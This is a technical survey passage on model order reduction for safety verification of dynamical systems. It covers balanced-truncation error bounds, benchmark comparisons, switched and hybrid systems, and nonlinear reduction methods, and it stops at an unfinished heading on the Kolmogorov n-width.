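A short derivation shows where the 4 comes from. In balanced coordinates, the impulse response of any stable model is $Ce^{At/2} \cdot e^{At/2}B$, a sum of products with one term per state. By the definition of the Gramians, both factors of the $i$-th product have energy $\sigma_i$ as functions of $t/2$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the integral of that product's absolute value by $2\sigma_i$, so the absolute value of the whole response integrates to at most twice the sum of the singular values.

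Now delete the last state of a balanced model with $j$ states. The error model has $j + (j-1) = 2j-1$ states. None of its singular values can exceed its largest gain, which is at most $2\sigma_j$ by the Enns-Glover theorem. Twice their sum is therefore at most $4(2j-1)\sigma_j$, and adding up the deletions gives

$$4\,w_{\max}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}(2j-1)\,\sigma_j .$$

The corrected formula is valid but usually very loose, because it assumes that every singular value of every error model is as large as possible. Doubling the sum of the actual error model's singular values gives a tighter bound, which is 0.0477 for the two-variable model. This requires solving two Lyapunov equations with $n+k$ variables, but no integration over time.

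Han and Krogh instead integrated $|h|$ numerically up to the time horizon. They tested this over 0.2 seconds on an electronic throttle with seven state variables. With five states left, the formula gave an error bound of 0.1116, while integration plus the error from the initial states gave 0.00318 for one output and 0.0003 for the other. With six states left, the formula gave 0.0069, and the bounds from integration plus initial-state error were below $10^{-6}$.

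### The part of the error that initial states cause

At any instant, $c(t)x_0$ is a linear function of the initial state, so over a polytope it is largest at a corner. Han and Krogh therefore simulated both models from every corner of the initial set. This gives tight bounds when few variables are uncertain, but for the 270-state space station model it would take about $10^{81}$ simulations. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions*, estimated that simulating a clamped beam with 49 uncertain quantities from every corner would take their computer between 9 and 18 million years.

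For a box there is no need to visit the corners. If the box has centre $m$ and half-widths $r_j$, the largest error in one output at time $t$ is exactly

$$|c(t)\,m| + \sum_j |c_j(t)|\,r_j .$$

For each output, one simulation of the error model with transposed matrices gives all $n$ entries of $c(t)$. Suppose both variables of the two-variable model start between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. At $t = 0$ the coefficients are $-0.0196$ and $0.9796$, so the error can reach $0.0999$. The error then falls quickly as the fast variable decays.

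The error bound also depends on whether the verifier adds the two parts of the error before or after taking their maximum over time. In this example, the part from the initial state peaks at the start, and the part from the input approaches 0.0354 only much later. Adding the two maxima gives 0.135, while adding the parts at each instant gives a peak error of 0.0999. A bound that changes with time can therefore leave a larger safe set.

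Tran and colleagues wanted a bound that avoids simulation. In balanced coordinates the distance of the state from the origin never grows while the input is zero. This follows from adding the two Lyapunov equations. If $\bar C$ is the output row of the error model and $\bar x_0$ its initial state, both in balanced coordinates, then

$$|c(t)\,x_0| \;\le\; \|\bar C\|\,\sup\|\bar x_0\| .$$

The preprint's formula has $\lambda_{\max}(\bar C^\top \bar C)$ where it should have $\|\bar C\|$. This is the square of the correct factor, and the preprint's proof leads to the version with the square root. In the example, $\|\bar C\| = 1.744$ and $\sup\|\bar x_0\| = 0.174$, so the correct bound is 0.304, about three times the real error. The printed formula gives 0.530, which is also a valid bound, but only because $\|\bar C\|$ exceeds 1 here.

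Multiplying both $B$ and $C$ by 0.1 exposes the mistake. Both Gramians shrink by the same factor, so the balanced coordinates don't change. The error shrinks tenfold to 0.00999, and the correct bound shrinks tenfold to 0.0304. The value given by the printed formula shrinks a hundredfold to 0.0053, so it no longer bounds the error.

The experiments seem to have used the correct version. *Large-Scale Linear Systems from Order-Reduction* (Tran, Nguyen and Johnson, 2017) gives the matrices of a 1,006-state model, for which $CB = 1600$. In balanced coordinates $B$ and $C$ have equal norms when there is one input and one output, so $\|\bar C\|$ is at least 40. The initial output can be as large as 0.145. The formula without the square root would therefore give at least $40 \times 0.145 = 5.8$, but the 2016 paper lists 1.3.

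The same paper has a tighter alternative, which searches for a positive definite matrix $P$ such that

$$\bar A^\top P + P\bar A < 0, \qquad \bar C^\top \bar C \le P ,$$

where $\bar A$ is the state matrix of the error model. The first condition makes $\bar x^\top P \bar x$ decrease over time, and the second keeps it at least as large as the squared error. The error can therefore never exceed the initial value of $\sqrt{\bar x^\top P \bar x}$. For a 28-state helicopter model reduced to 10 states, this lowered the initial-state bounds for the two outputs from 0.27 and 0.93 to 0.0085 and 0.021. The search took 13 seconds there, but it ran out of time on the space station model.

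### Approximate bisimulation

The function $\bar x^\top P \bar x$ is an example of a simulation function, meaning a function of both models' states that bounds their output difference and stays bounded as they run. Antoine Girard and George Pappas built a general theory of such comparisons. In a 2007 paper on constrained linear systems, they define an approximate bisimulation of precision $\delta$ as a relation between the states of two models with two properties:

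- Whenever two states are related, their outputs differ by at most $\delta$.
- Whatever one model does from a related pair of states, the other can match it so that the states remain related.

If every initial state of the original has a related initial state in the reduced-order model, the outputs stay within $\delta$ of each other forever. A safety proof needs this matching in one direction only, because the reduced-order model must reproduce every behavior of the original but may also have others. When two deterministic linear models receive the same input, their initial states determine their trajectories, so a bound on $e(t)$ is enough to establish the relation.

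The definition is more useful when the models are of different kinds or when one of them is nondeterministic. It also does not require stability, so it applies to some models that balanced truncation cannot handle. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) applies simulation functions to systems whose equations are unknown.

Girard and Pappas compute the precision for linear models by solving matrix inequalities with about $n^2/2$ unknowns. Tran and colleagues estimate that the work grows as $n^6$. They compared this method with their own on several models. When the 48-state building model was reduced to 25 states, Girard and Pappas's method gave the better bound, 0.0096 against 0.013. When the helicopter model was reduced to 10 states, it gave a bound of 160, while Tran and colleagues' method gave 0.03 and 0.053 for the two outputs. Tran and colleagues attribute the large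 bound to badly conditioned matrices. Girard and Pappas's method also ran out of time on the space station model.

### What the experiments established

Tran and colleagues used SpaceEx on a laptop with a limit of two hours per run. They analysed each model over 20 time units, first in full and then after balanced truncation. The table lists the smallest reduced-order model they tried in each case. The total time includes computing the error bound.

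| Model | States | Full model | Reduced, total time | Time for the bound | Error bound | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 28 → 10 | 287 s | 81 s | 13 s | 0.053 | 10 |
| Building | 48 → 6 | 893 s | 43.5 s | 24 s | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Partial differential equation | 84 → 6 | over 2 h | 401.9 s | 370 s | 0.033 | 12 |
| Space station | 270 → 10 | over 2 h | 84.8 s | 12 s | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
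| 1,006-state model | 1,006 → 10 | over 2 h | 82.8 s | 48 s | 1.4 | 45 |

The speed-ups are large, but the last two columns matter as much as the timings because a short running time does not prove safety. The building is the clearest case. Its error bound of 0.012 exceeds the limit of 0.008, so the reduced output would have to stay below $0.008 - 0.012 = -0.004$ to prove safety. Bak and Duggirala found that the real output rises above 0.004. According to the corner simulations in the 2016 paper, the six-state model is never wrong by more than 0.0058, so at that moment its output is at least $-0.0018$. This is above $-0.004$, so the check is bound to be inconclusive, although the reduced-order model took only a twentieth of the time. This result fits the slow decay of the building's Hankel singular values.

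The 1,006-state model has a different problem. Its output can exceed the limit of 45 if its input may vary freely between $-1$ and 1, so the model is unsafe under those inputs. It contains a lightly damped oscillator with a frequency of 100 radians per unit of time. With the matrices that Tran and colleagues print, an input of $\sin(100t)$ drives the output to about 100, whereas under a constant input of 1 the output settles at only about 7.5. Bak and Duggirala learned from the benchmark's designers that the limits came from a finite number of simulations with constant inputs. No sound method could prove this limit for varying inputs, so the 82.8 seconds measure only how long the analysis takes.

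For the partial differential equation, the formulas work well without any simulation. Its singular values decay so fast that the input part of the bound is about $10^{-5}$, even with the correct factor of 4. The simple initial-state formula adds 0.89, which lowers the limit moderately, from 12 to 11.1. Both formulas take 1.7 seconds to evaluate instead of 370.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the space station is safe, but their verdict depends on which bound they used for the inputs. With ten states left, the formula gives a bound of 1.7 (3.4 with the correct factor), while the output has to stay within 0.0005 of zero. Numerical integration gives at most 0.00009. They therefore used the formula for the initial states and the integrated value for the inputs, which gives total bounds of 0.00044, 0.00028 and 0.0003 for the three outputs.

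The third output's limit then shrinks from 0.0005 to 0.0002. One of the other inequalities, $-440y_1 - 898y_2 \le 0.68$, tightens to $-440\hat y_1 - 898\hat y_2 \le 0.235$. The reduced model's reachable set satisfied all the stricter inequalities. The proof needed a separate bound for each output, because a single precision for the whole output vector, as in an approximate bisimulation, would be 0.0006. That exceeds the third output's original limit of 0.0005, so no outputs would count as safe.

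The verdict is good numerical evidence but not a rigorous proof. Tran and colleagues warn that simulation can underestimate the integral, so they propose multiplying the simulated bounds by $1+\gamma$, assuming the relative numerical error is below $\gamma$. Their method does not establish this assumption, and the published bounds for the station are the plain sums, with no visible margin. There is also little room to add a margin, since Bak and Duggirala found that the third output exceeds 0.00017 in magnitude within half a second, even under constant inputs. A rigorous version would enclose the integral of $|h|$ with interval arithmetic, or use the singular values of the error model if they are small enough.

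### Verifying the full model directly

The comparison with SpaceEx made reduction look more necessary than it was. Tran and colleagues used a time step of 0.001 for every benchmark and noted that better settings might let SpaceEx handle some of the full models. Althoff argues that modern tools, even without reduction, would outperform Han and Krogh's 2004 method because the tools' running time no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables.

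Bak and Duggirala ran the same benchmarks at full order. They tracked how each unit vector evolves and combined the results by linearity. At each time step, they used a linear program to search for an initial state that leads to an unsafe one. On a six-core desktop, the building took between 0.6 and 8.9 seconds, the station between 2.9 seconds and 7 minutes 44 seconds, and the 1,006-state model between 30 seconds and 49 minutes, depending on the time step and the method. They also found a violation of the clamped beam's limit that the designers' simulations had missed.

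These results are for constant inputs and hold only at the ends of the time steps. With steps of 0.1, the analysis reported that the building stays within a limit of 0.004, although it crosses that limit at about time 0.07. The violation was detected with smaller steps. A verifier can also account for behavior between steps by enlarging the initial set to include all states reached during the first step, but this makes the result looser.

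The method scales much further when the requirement involves few quantities. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2019), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, start from the observation that a safety check rarely needs the whole matrix $e^{At}$. If the initial states vary in $i$ directions, listed as the columns of a matrix $E$, and the requirement involves $o$ outputs, the check needs only the $o \times i$ matrix

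$$C\,e^{At}E .$$

The program computes it either column by column, by simulating the model from each column of $E$, or row by row, by simulating the transposed model from each row of $C$, whichever needs fewer simulations. Each simulation uses a Krylov subspace, which grows until an error bound falls below $10^{-6}$.

With this method, Bak and colleagues checked a circuit with 10,923 variables in 3.8 seconds on a 40-core machine, compared with 24 hours for the 2017 method. Their largest example, a heated block divided into a grid of $1000 \times 1000 \times 1000$ points with one variable per point, took about 30 hours. The fine grid mattered because the highest computed temperature at the centre fell from 0.0293 with ten points per side to 0.0088 with 1000. A bound on the error of model reduction does not cover this difference, which arises before the reduction starts.

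The block had a particularly favourable structure, with one uncertain initial direction, one output, and a sparse symmetric matrix. The running time grows as a problem departs from this structure. The analysis uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, discrete time steps and constant forcing, so the billion-variable result is not a sound proof for continuous time and varying inputs. Each simulation has its own subspace, so no single reduced-order model replaces the original.

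Other direct methods, including Althoff's Krylov method, handle continuous time and varying inputs at a smaller scale. Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2022) keep the matrices at full size but split the sets into small blocks. In *Decomposing reach set computations with low-dimensional sets and high-dimensional matrices*, they report a continuous-time analysis with more than 10,000 variables. For a single safety check on a stable linear model without switching, a direct method is now usually better than reducing the model first, because it needs no bound on the reduction error.

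Reduction is still useful when the small model is used in a computation whose running time rises steeply with dimension, such as intersecting with guards or designing a controller on a grid. It also helps when an engineer wants to check many requirements or input ranges on the same outputs, because the balancing and the error integrals only have to be computed once. Bogomolov and colleagues regard reduction as a possible preprocessing step for their method, with the two approximation errors combined. In each case, the singular values must decay fast enough to leave a usable safe set, and the requirement must involve only a few outputs, because each extra output needs its own error bound and may leave fewer states to delete.

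## Reduction when the system switches modes

A hybrid system has different equations in each mode, so an engineer can reduce each mode separately and compute its error bound. The error of a run that switches between modes can exceed the largest of these bounds, because each bound holds only if the reduced-order model enters the mode with the correct state. After a switch, the model starts from the state computed by the previous mode's reduced model, which may already contain error.

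The previous mode's reduced model may not have tracked the quantities the new mode needs, because each mode has its own balanced coordinates. A combination of variables can be hard to reach and observe in one mode and easy in another, and Gosea, Petreczky and colleagues (2017) point out in *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems* that in general no single choice of coordinates balances all modes. Suppose a state has the value 0.05 and the output in mode 1 multiplies it by 0.1. Deleting the state in mode 1 changes the output by only 0.005. If the output in mode 2 multiplies the same state by 10, the output is wrong by 0.5 immediately after the switch. The reduced-order model of mode 2 may well keep this state, but the model of mode 1 cannot supply its value at the switch.

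### How errors accumulate

Let $e_i$ be the size of the state error just after the $i$-th switch. Suppose that at most a fraction $\rho$ of it survives the next switch, and that each stay in a mode, together with the switch that ends it, adds at most $\eta$. Then

$$e_{i+1} \le \rho\, e_i + \eta .$$

If $\rho < 1$, the bound converges to $\eta/(1-\rho)$. For $\eta = 0.01$, this limit is 0.02 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.1 when $\rho = 0.9$. If $\rho = 1$, the bound grows by $\eta$ at every switch, without limit. The value of $\eta$ must hold for every state from which the system may switch, so the verifier must bound the deleted states as well as the outputs.

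Whether $\rho$ is below one depends on the dwell time, the minimum time $\tau_d$ that the system spends in a mode before it switches again. Suppose an error left to itself shrinks at least as fast as $c\,e^{-\lambda t}$ in every mode, where $c \ge 1$ allows for temporary growth, and a reset enlarges it by a factor of at most $\kappa$. The condition is then

$$\kappa\, c\, e^{-\lambda \tau_d} \le \rho < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tau_d \ge \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\kappa c}{\rho}.$$

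Without a dwell time, even stable modes can produce an unstable system, for example

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -4 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 4 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each mode alone is a decaying oscillation with $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. From $(1, 0)$, mode 1 takes the state to $(0, -1.85)$ in 0.785 time units, and mode 2 then takes it to $(-3.42, 0)$ in another 0.785. If the system keeps switching at this pace, the state grows without limit, and the reduction error can too. A dwell time of more than 6.9 prevents this growth, and a dwell time of 13.9 gives $\rho = 0.5$.

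### Switching at known times

Tran and colleagues study systems that switch modes on a fixed, repeating schedule, with resets that put the state into a known set at every switch. Each stay in a mode is therefore a separate verification problem with a known starting set, and errors from earlier modes do not carry over. Each mode has its own error bound, so the stricter safety limits for the reduced-order model differ by mode.

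The example has two motors that turn one way for 0.1 seconds and the other way for 0.15. The model is reduced from eight variables to five. In the first mode, the error is at most 0.0234 for the first motor's position and 0.0189 for the difference between the two positions. In the second mode, the bounds are 0.0228 and 0.0177. The unsafe regions are ellipses, which are enlarged by 57% in every direction to allow for the errors. The reachable outputs still avoid the enlarged ellipses for 20 seconds.

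This example does not test the harder parts of the problem. Both modes have the same $A$ and $C$, and $B$ only changes sign, so the modes share their Gramians and balanced coordinates. The resets are also unrealistic for a motor. The controller settles within 0.04 seconds at a position of at least 0.16, and the next switch instantly returns the first motor to within 0.001 of zero. A real shaft's position changes continuously, so the error at the end of one mode would carry over into the next. When the switching schedule is known in advance, *A time-varying Gramian based model reduction approach for Linear Switched Systems* instead treats the switched system as a single linear model whose matrices change with time.

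### Switching imposed from outside

An operator or a supervisory program may also switch the system at times that the verifier does not know in advance. The full-order and reduced-order models then receive the same sequence of switches, but the error bound has to hold for every possible sequence.

Petreczky, Wisniewski and Leth (2013), in *Balanced truncation for linear switched systems*, an earlier paper with the same title, look for one pair of matrices $P$ and $Q$ that satisfies

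$$A_q P + P A_q^\top + B_q B_q^\top < 0, \qquad A_q^\top Q + Q A_q + C_q^\top C_q < 0$$

in every mode $q$, where "$< 0$" means negative definite. All modes then share the same coordinates, and the Enns-Glover formula, twice the sum of the deleted singular values, holds for any switching sequence. However, $x^\top Q x$ has to decrease in every mode when there is no input. No such $Q$ exists for the two oscillating modes above, since switching can make them unstable. Petreczky and colleagues themselves warn that the method might be very conservative.

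Gosea and colleagues gave each mode its own Gramians in 2017 and linked them through the resets. For two modes, the controllability Gramian of mode 1 satisfies

$$A_1P_1 + P_1A_1^\top + K_2P_2K_2^\top + B_1B_1^\top = 0,$$

where $K_2$ is the reset from mode 2 to mode 1. The third term accounts for states that arrive from mode 2. In the journal version, Gosea and colleagues show that these Gramians exist if the reset matrices are small enough. Their error bound needs a minimum dwell time.

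In 2020, Gosea and colleagues removed the dwell time by putting separate conditions on the resets. Each mode has its own $P_q$ and $Q_q$, which satisfy the two inequalities above. If a switch from mode $q$ to mode $q^+$ changes the state from $x$ to $Mx$, they also require

$$M^\top Q_{q^+} M \le Q_q, \qquad M P_q M^\top \le P_{q^+}.$$

The first condition prevents a jump from increasing $x^\top Q_q x$, which limits the energy of the output still to come. The second prevents it from increasing $x^\top P_q^{-1} x$, which is at most the input energy spent so far. As Gosea and colleagues prove, the function $V$ from the short proof of the Enns-Glover bound then never increases at a switch, so the argument holds for the whole run. If the reduced-order model keeps $k_q$ states in mode $q$, the result is

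$$\|y - \hat y\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sum_{q}\;\sum_{i > k_q} \sigma_{q,i}\;\|w\|_2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the energy. The sum runs over modes and not over switches, so the bound is the same after a thousand switches as after one.

The bound can be too loose to use. In the paper's four-mode example, the first reduction deletes one state in mode 1 and one in mode 3, with singular values 1.65 and 2.33, so the factor in front of $\|w\|_2$ is 7.97. The test input has a norm of about 5.6 over the 15-second simulation, so the bound allows an error of about 45. The output never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so its norm is at most 7.7, and even a model that always outputs zero would satisfy the bound.

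The conditions on the resets can also be impossible to satisfy. In the same example, the solver found no Gramians until Gosea and colleagues divided all the reset matrices by three. It failed with the original matrices because the system's definition allows several switches at the same instant, and one trip through modes 4, 3, 1, 2 and back to 4 multiplies the size of some states by 2.41 before any mode has had time to damp them. A dwell time would give the modes time to do so, but the 2020 conditions cannot take one into account.

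Like the Enns-Glover bound, this one does not limit the peak error. It also requires both models to switch at the same moments.

### When the state triggers the switch

In a thermostat, the temperature triggers the switch, so an error in the temperature becomes an error in the switching time. If the error is 0.1 degrees and the temperature crosses its threshold at 0.05 degrees per second, the reduced-order model may switch up to 2 seconds too early or too late. Until both have switched, the full and reduced models follow different equations.

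If all rooms in the ring cool together, their temperature is falling at 0.20 degrees per hour when it reaches 19 °C and the heaters turn on, and it then rises at 0.42 degrees per hour. A reduced-order model that is 0.1 °C too warm switches half an hour late. By then the real temperature is back up to 19.21 °C while the model is at 19 °C, so the error has doubled and changed sign. In this example, a switch multiplies the size of the error by the speed of temperature change after the switch divided by the speed before it. Turning the heaters off at 21 °C multiplies it by $0.22/0.36 = 0.61$, and decay within the two modes brings the error back to 0.1 °C by the end of the cycle.

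The half-hour delay therefore never shrinks. Over a full cycle $\rho$ equals one, so new errors can add up indefinitely, even though each mode is stable and lasts for hours. The delay is harmless when the requirement is a single temperature limit, since both models stay between 19 and 21 °C, but it matters when the requirement compares several rooms or limits how many heaters run at once.

A grazing trajectory, which only just touches or misses the threshold, causes a worse problem. If the real signal peaks 0.05 below the threshold and the error can be 0.1, the reduced-order model may switch when the real system never does. The error divided by the crossing speed no longer bounds the delay, because the speed at the peak is zero.

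A sound method has to let the reduced-order model do everything the real system might do. Every variable that appears in a guard or an invariant has to be an output, so that the error bound covers it. The verifier then enlarges the guards and invariants by that bound. If a heater turns off at 21 °C and the error is at most 0.1, the reduced-order model may switch at any temperature from 20.9 to 21.1. When a set of states enters this band but might not cross it, the verifier follows both branches, one that switches and one that stays. After a switch, the starting set for the new mode also has to allow for the states that the reduction deleted. Tran and colleagues outline the treatment of guards and invariants only as future work.

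These effects make the analysis slower and the result looser. A signal that moves at 0.05 per second takes 4 seconds to cross a band 0.2 wide. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, about 40 sets can each start a new sequence in the next mode, unless the tool merges them. Ten grazing encounters can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ branches. The error bound at each switch must include the error added at earlier switches, so the bands widen during the run. If every room in a building has a thermostat, every room temperature must be an output, which leaves fewer states to delete.

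Papadopoulos and Prandini (2016), in *Model Reduction of Switched Affine Systems*, accept a statistical guarantee instead. They reduce each mode by singular perturbation and keep the same guards, but trigger them with the reduced-order model's outputs. Most of their work is on choosing the state from which the reduced-order model restarts after a switch. The simplest rule reconstructs the full state, converts it to the new mode's coordinates and drops the weak coordinates. A better rule chooses the starting state whose later output, without any input, is closest to that of the full-order model. Rules that also force the output to stay continuous made the approximation worse.

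They tested the rules on four rooms with four heaters, of which only three could be active at once. The model has eight states and the same matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ in every mode, so one balancing works for all of them. In simulation, the accuracy dropped noticeably with fewer than five states, although the largest Hankel singular values, 0.993, 0.026 and 0.001, suggest that one would be enough. A likely reason is that the Gramians account for only the weather as an input. The weather affects all rooms in much the same way, while the heaters create differences between them.

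To choose the order, Papadopoulos and Prandini compared the two models in 778 random runs of 200 minutes. For each moment of the full-order run, they took the closest output that the reduced-order model reached at any time, so a delay alone did not count as an error. With 99.9999% confidence, the resulting distance holds for at least 90% of runs. This is useful for estimating probabilities, but a sound verdict has to cover all runs. They report that a dwell time of five minutes made the approximation worse under all six restart rules. A dwell time lets errors in the state die out, but it does not correct errors in the switching times.

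### Controllers that switch at clock ticks

If the system can switch only at the ticks of a clock, a small error cannot shift a switch slightly in time, but it can still change which mode is chosen. Le Coënt, de Vuyst and colleagues (2015), in *Guaranteed control of switched control systems using model order reduction*, use a reduced-order model to design controllers that switch this way. The modes of their plants share a single matrix $A$ and differ only in the value of the input, such as a heater being on or off. One balanced truncation therefore serves all modes, and the single-mode error bound for the largest input covers every switching sequence.

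The design algorithm starts with a box of states and looks for a short sequence of modes, called a pattern, that returns every state in the box to the box and brings the output into a target range. If there is no such pattern, it halves the box along every axis and tries again with each piece. This splits a two-dimensional box into four pieces and an 11-dimensional box into 2,048. Le Coënt and colleagues consider the method intractable from about 15 dimensions upwards.

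They propose two ways of using the result:

- The offline controller computes the whole sequence of modes on the reduced-order model and applies it to the real plant. Its output then reaches the target range enlarged by the worst error over all time.
- The online controller looks at the plant's actual state after each pattern, projects it onto the reduced coordinates and selects the next pattern from there. Errors cannot build up from one pattern to the next, so the margin depends only on the length of the current pattern. In return, every pattern has to bring the reduced state back into a smaller box, which leaves room for the projection error.

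| Plant | States | Time to compute the controller | Target range for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | 11 → 2 | 106 s | 0.0015 to 0.0025 |
| Heated metal plate | 897 → 2 | 5 s | 0.06 to 0.09 °C |

Le Coënt and colleagues plot the error margins as lines but give no numerical values. They describe the offline margin for the column as relatively pessimistic and the online margins as much more satisfying.

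The guarantee applies only at the end of each pattern. In the simulation of the plate, the temperature leaves the target range during the second pattern and returns by its end. To prevent this, the algorithm can also check every intermediate step against a safe range narrowed by the error bound. The online controller also needs the full state, which is 897 temperatures for the plate, but the sensors measure only the output. The proof assumes that the controller can reconstruct the reduced state exactly. With a real estimator, the margin would also have to include the estimation error.

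## Reducing nonlinear and unknown systems

Balanced truncation needs the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. A nonlinear system has no such matrices, and for an unknown system the engineer has only measurements. Most methods for these cases therefore use recorded trajectories to choose the reduced coordinates. The recordings cover only some of the permitted behaviours, so a sound error bound needs further assumptions or calculations.

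### Proper orthogonal decomposition

The most common method is proper orthogonal decomposition. An engineer simulates $\dot x = f(x)$ from several starting points and stores $N$ of the resulting states, called snapshots, as the columns of an $n \times N$ matrix $X$. The singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ then ranks directions in the state space by how much the snapshots extend along them. The first $k$ columns of $U$ form a matrix $U_k$, which spans the $k$-dimensional subspace closest to the snapshots. The squared distances from the snapshots to this subspace add up to the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The reduced-order model is

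$$\dot z = U_k^\top f(U_k z), \qquad \hat x = U_k z .$$

The reduced model rebuilds a full state from the reduced state $z$, evaluates the right-hand side $f$ of the original equations there, and keeps only the part of the velocity that lies in the subspace. If $f$ is a polynomial of low degree, the engineer can multiply out the matrices in advance. Otherwise every step still evaluates all $n$ equations, and saving time requires a second approximation that evaluates only some of them.

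Proper orthogonal decomposition ranks variables only by how much they move, so it can delete a variable that barely moves even if the output depends strongly on it. Balancing also accounts for each variable's effect on the outputs.

A small error on the snapshots does not limit the error on other trajectories. Consider

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 - x_2^3 ,$$

and suppose every simulation starts with $x_2 = 0$. Then $x_2$ stays at zero, the second singular value is exactly zero, and a model with one state reproduces every snapshot perfectly. If the real system starts with $x_2 = 0.01$, however, $x_2$ reaches 0.83 after five time units and settles at 1, while the reduced-order model keeps it at zero. A verifier that used this model would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ never exceeds 0.5. Adding snapshots helps only if at least one of them has a nonzero $x_2$, and with hundreds of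 variables there are many such directions to miss.

Some analysts nevertheless verify the reduced-order model and enlarge its reachable set by an error estimated from simulations. The estimate can be accurate when a good small model exists, but the method is not sound.

### Why rigorous bounds grow with time

A rigorous bound has to account for how the system amplifies errors. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $f$, which means that $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L|x - y|$ for any two states in the region of interest. The rebuilt trajectory $\hat x$ follows the original equations except for a residual, the part of the velocity that the projection removes. If the residual never exceeds $\varepsilon$ anywhere the reduced-order model can go, the error $e = x - \hat x$ satisfies

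$$|e(t)| \;\le\; e^{Lt}\,|e(0)| + \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

With $L = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and no initial error, the bound is 2.2 at time 1 and about 48,500 at time 2.

The real error may be far smaller, because $L$ limits how fast the distance between two trajectories can change, whether it grows or shrinks. The system $\dot x = -10x$ also has $L = 10$, but its trajectories converge, and a residual of 0.001 can never cause an error above 0.0001. A one-sided constant $\mu$, for which $(x-y)^\top(f(x)-f(y)) \le \mu|x-y|^2$, distinguishes growth from decay and can replace $L$ in the bound. Here $\mu = -10$, which gives the correct limit of 0.0001. If trajectories move apart somewhere in the region, $\mu$ is positive and the bound again grows exponentially.

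### Changing the order while the system runs

Exponential growth does little harm over a few steps. Model predictive control needs only short predictions, because at every time step the controller plans the next $N$ inputs, applies the first, measures the state and plans again. Asadi and Sharma (2026), in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, use this to choose the order of the model afresh at each step. Their error bound for a model with $q$ states is

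$$r_{j+1} = \rho\, r_j + \delta_q ,$$

where $\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant for one time step and $\delta_q$ bounds the error that the model adds in that step. In their test system $\rho = 1.215$. The plan covers six steps, so the error present after the first one grows by a factor of at most 2.6. Over fifty steps the factor would be about 14,000.

The safe states are exactly those where a function $h$ is nonnegative. Each planned step must satisfy $h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge \beta\, h(x)$ with $0 \le \beta < 1$, so $h$ may shrink but can't become negative. The controller checks the first step on the full-order model, starting from the measured state, and checks the later steps on the reduced-order model with a margin for $r_j$. The plan must also end in a small terminal set where a fixed backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the controller later finds no acceptable plan,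 it finishes the last accepted one and then switches to the backup.

The search for a plan starts at the order selected for performance alone and raises it until a plan passes every check. At full order the model error is zero. The test system had 160 variables, and the performance criterion always selected a one-state model. The certified order rose to 32 as the system approached the safety boundary and fell afterwards. When a controller used the one-state model without a certificate, the system repeatedly crossed the boundary. Raising the order sometimes increased the error bound before reducing it, so every order needs its own check. The adaptive controller was generally faster than full-order control when a low order passed, but near the boundary the larger models and repeated searches made it slower.

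This design also shows how a verifier can safely use coordinates that come from samples. Asadi and Sharma rank directions by their effect on performance and reconstruct the full state using the covariance of training states, but neither step guarantees anything about unseen states. The guarantee comes from $\delta_q$, which they compute from the equations for any reduced state and input. The same approach would work with a subspace from proper orthogonal decomposition. The approach requires exact equations, measurements of the full state, and a plant without disturbances.

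### Linearising before reducing

Another way to limit the growth of the error is to turn the nonlinear equations into a larger linear system and then reduce that. Boreale and Collodi (2022), in *Linearization, Model Reduction and Reachability in Nonlinear ODEs*, demonstrate this on the Van der Pol oscillator,

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2 - x_1 .$$

The only nonlinear term is $x_1^2 x_2$. If it becomes a third variable $z_3$, next to $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, the equations are

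$$\dot z_1 = z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -z_1 + z_2 - z_3, \qquad \dot z_3 = z_3 + (2x_1x_2^2 - x_1^3 - x_1^4x_2).$$

Dropping the bracketed terms leaves a linear system. This procedure is called Carleman linearisation. Adding the bracketed monomials as further variables raises the order of the neglected terms and makes the approximation more accurate at short times.

The number of monomials grows quickly. With 20 original variables there are 53,129 of degree five or less. Boreale and Collodi therefore project the linear system onto a Krylov subspace of dimension $m$ without ever forming the large matrix. For a quantity of interest with coefficient vector $v$, they prove that the error is at most

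$$\|v\| \int_0^t |h(x(\tau))| \;\big|\big(e^{(t-\tau)H^\top}\big)_{1,m}\big|\, d\tau ,$$

where $H$ is the $m \times m$ reduced matrix and $h$ here stands for the remainder left by the neglected terms. If $H$ is stable, the second factor never exceeds a constant $D$. The error can then stay bounded for all time, provided the remainder dies out quickly enough along the real trajectory.

The real trajectory is unknown, so the remainder must be bounded over a set known to contain the trajectory. Boreale and Collodi divide time into short steps, obtain a rough enclosure for each step from standard reachability analysis, and use the linear model to tighten it. They compared the method with two established tools, Flow* and CORA, on three systems over five time units. The table shows how long each analysis ran before its sets exploded, and their average area up to that point. Flow* used its most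 precise setting, order 10.

| System | Flow* | CORA | Boreale and Collodi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 5.0, area 0.13 | 5.0, area 0.18 | 5.0, area 0.07 |
| Stable equilibrium | 1.5, area 6.10 | 0.6, area 5.34 | 5.0, area 0.62 |
| Predator and prey | 5.0, area 4.35 | 2.2, area 1.27 | 5.0, area 1.57 |

The new method was the only one to complete all three analyses with small sets. Its Python prototype took 64 to 95 seconds per system, usually longer than the optimised tools. All three systems have only two variables, so the reduced linear models, which have four or five, are larger than the originals. The experiments support the claim of better accuracy, but they do not test whether the method can handle many variables.

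### The Kolmogorov n-width

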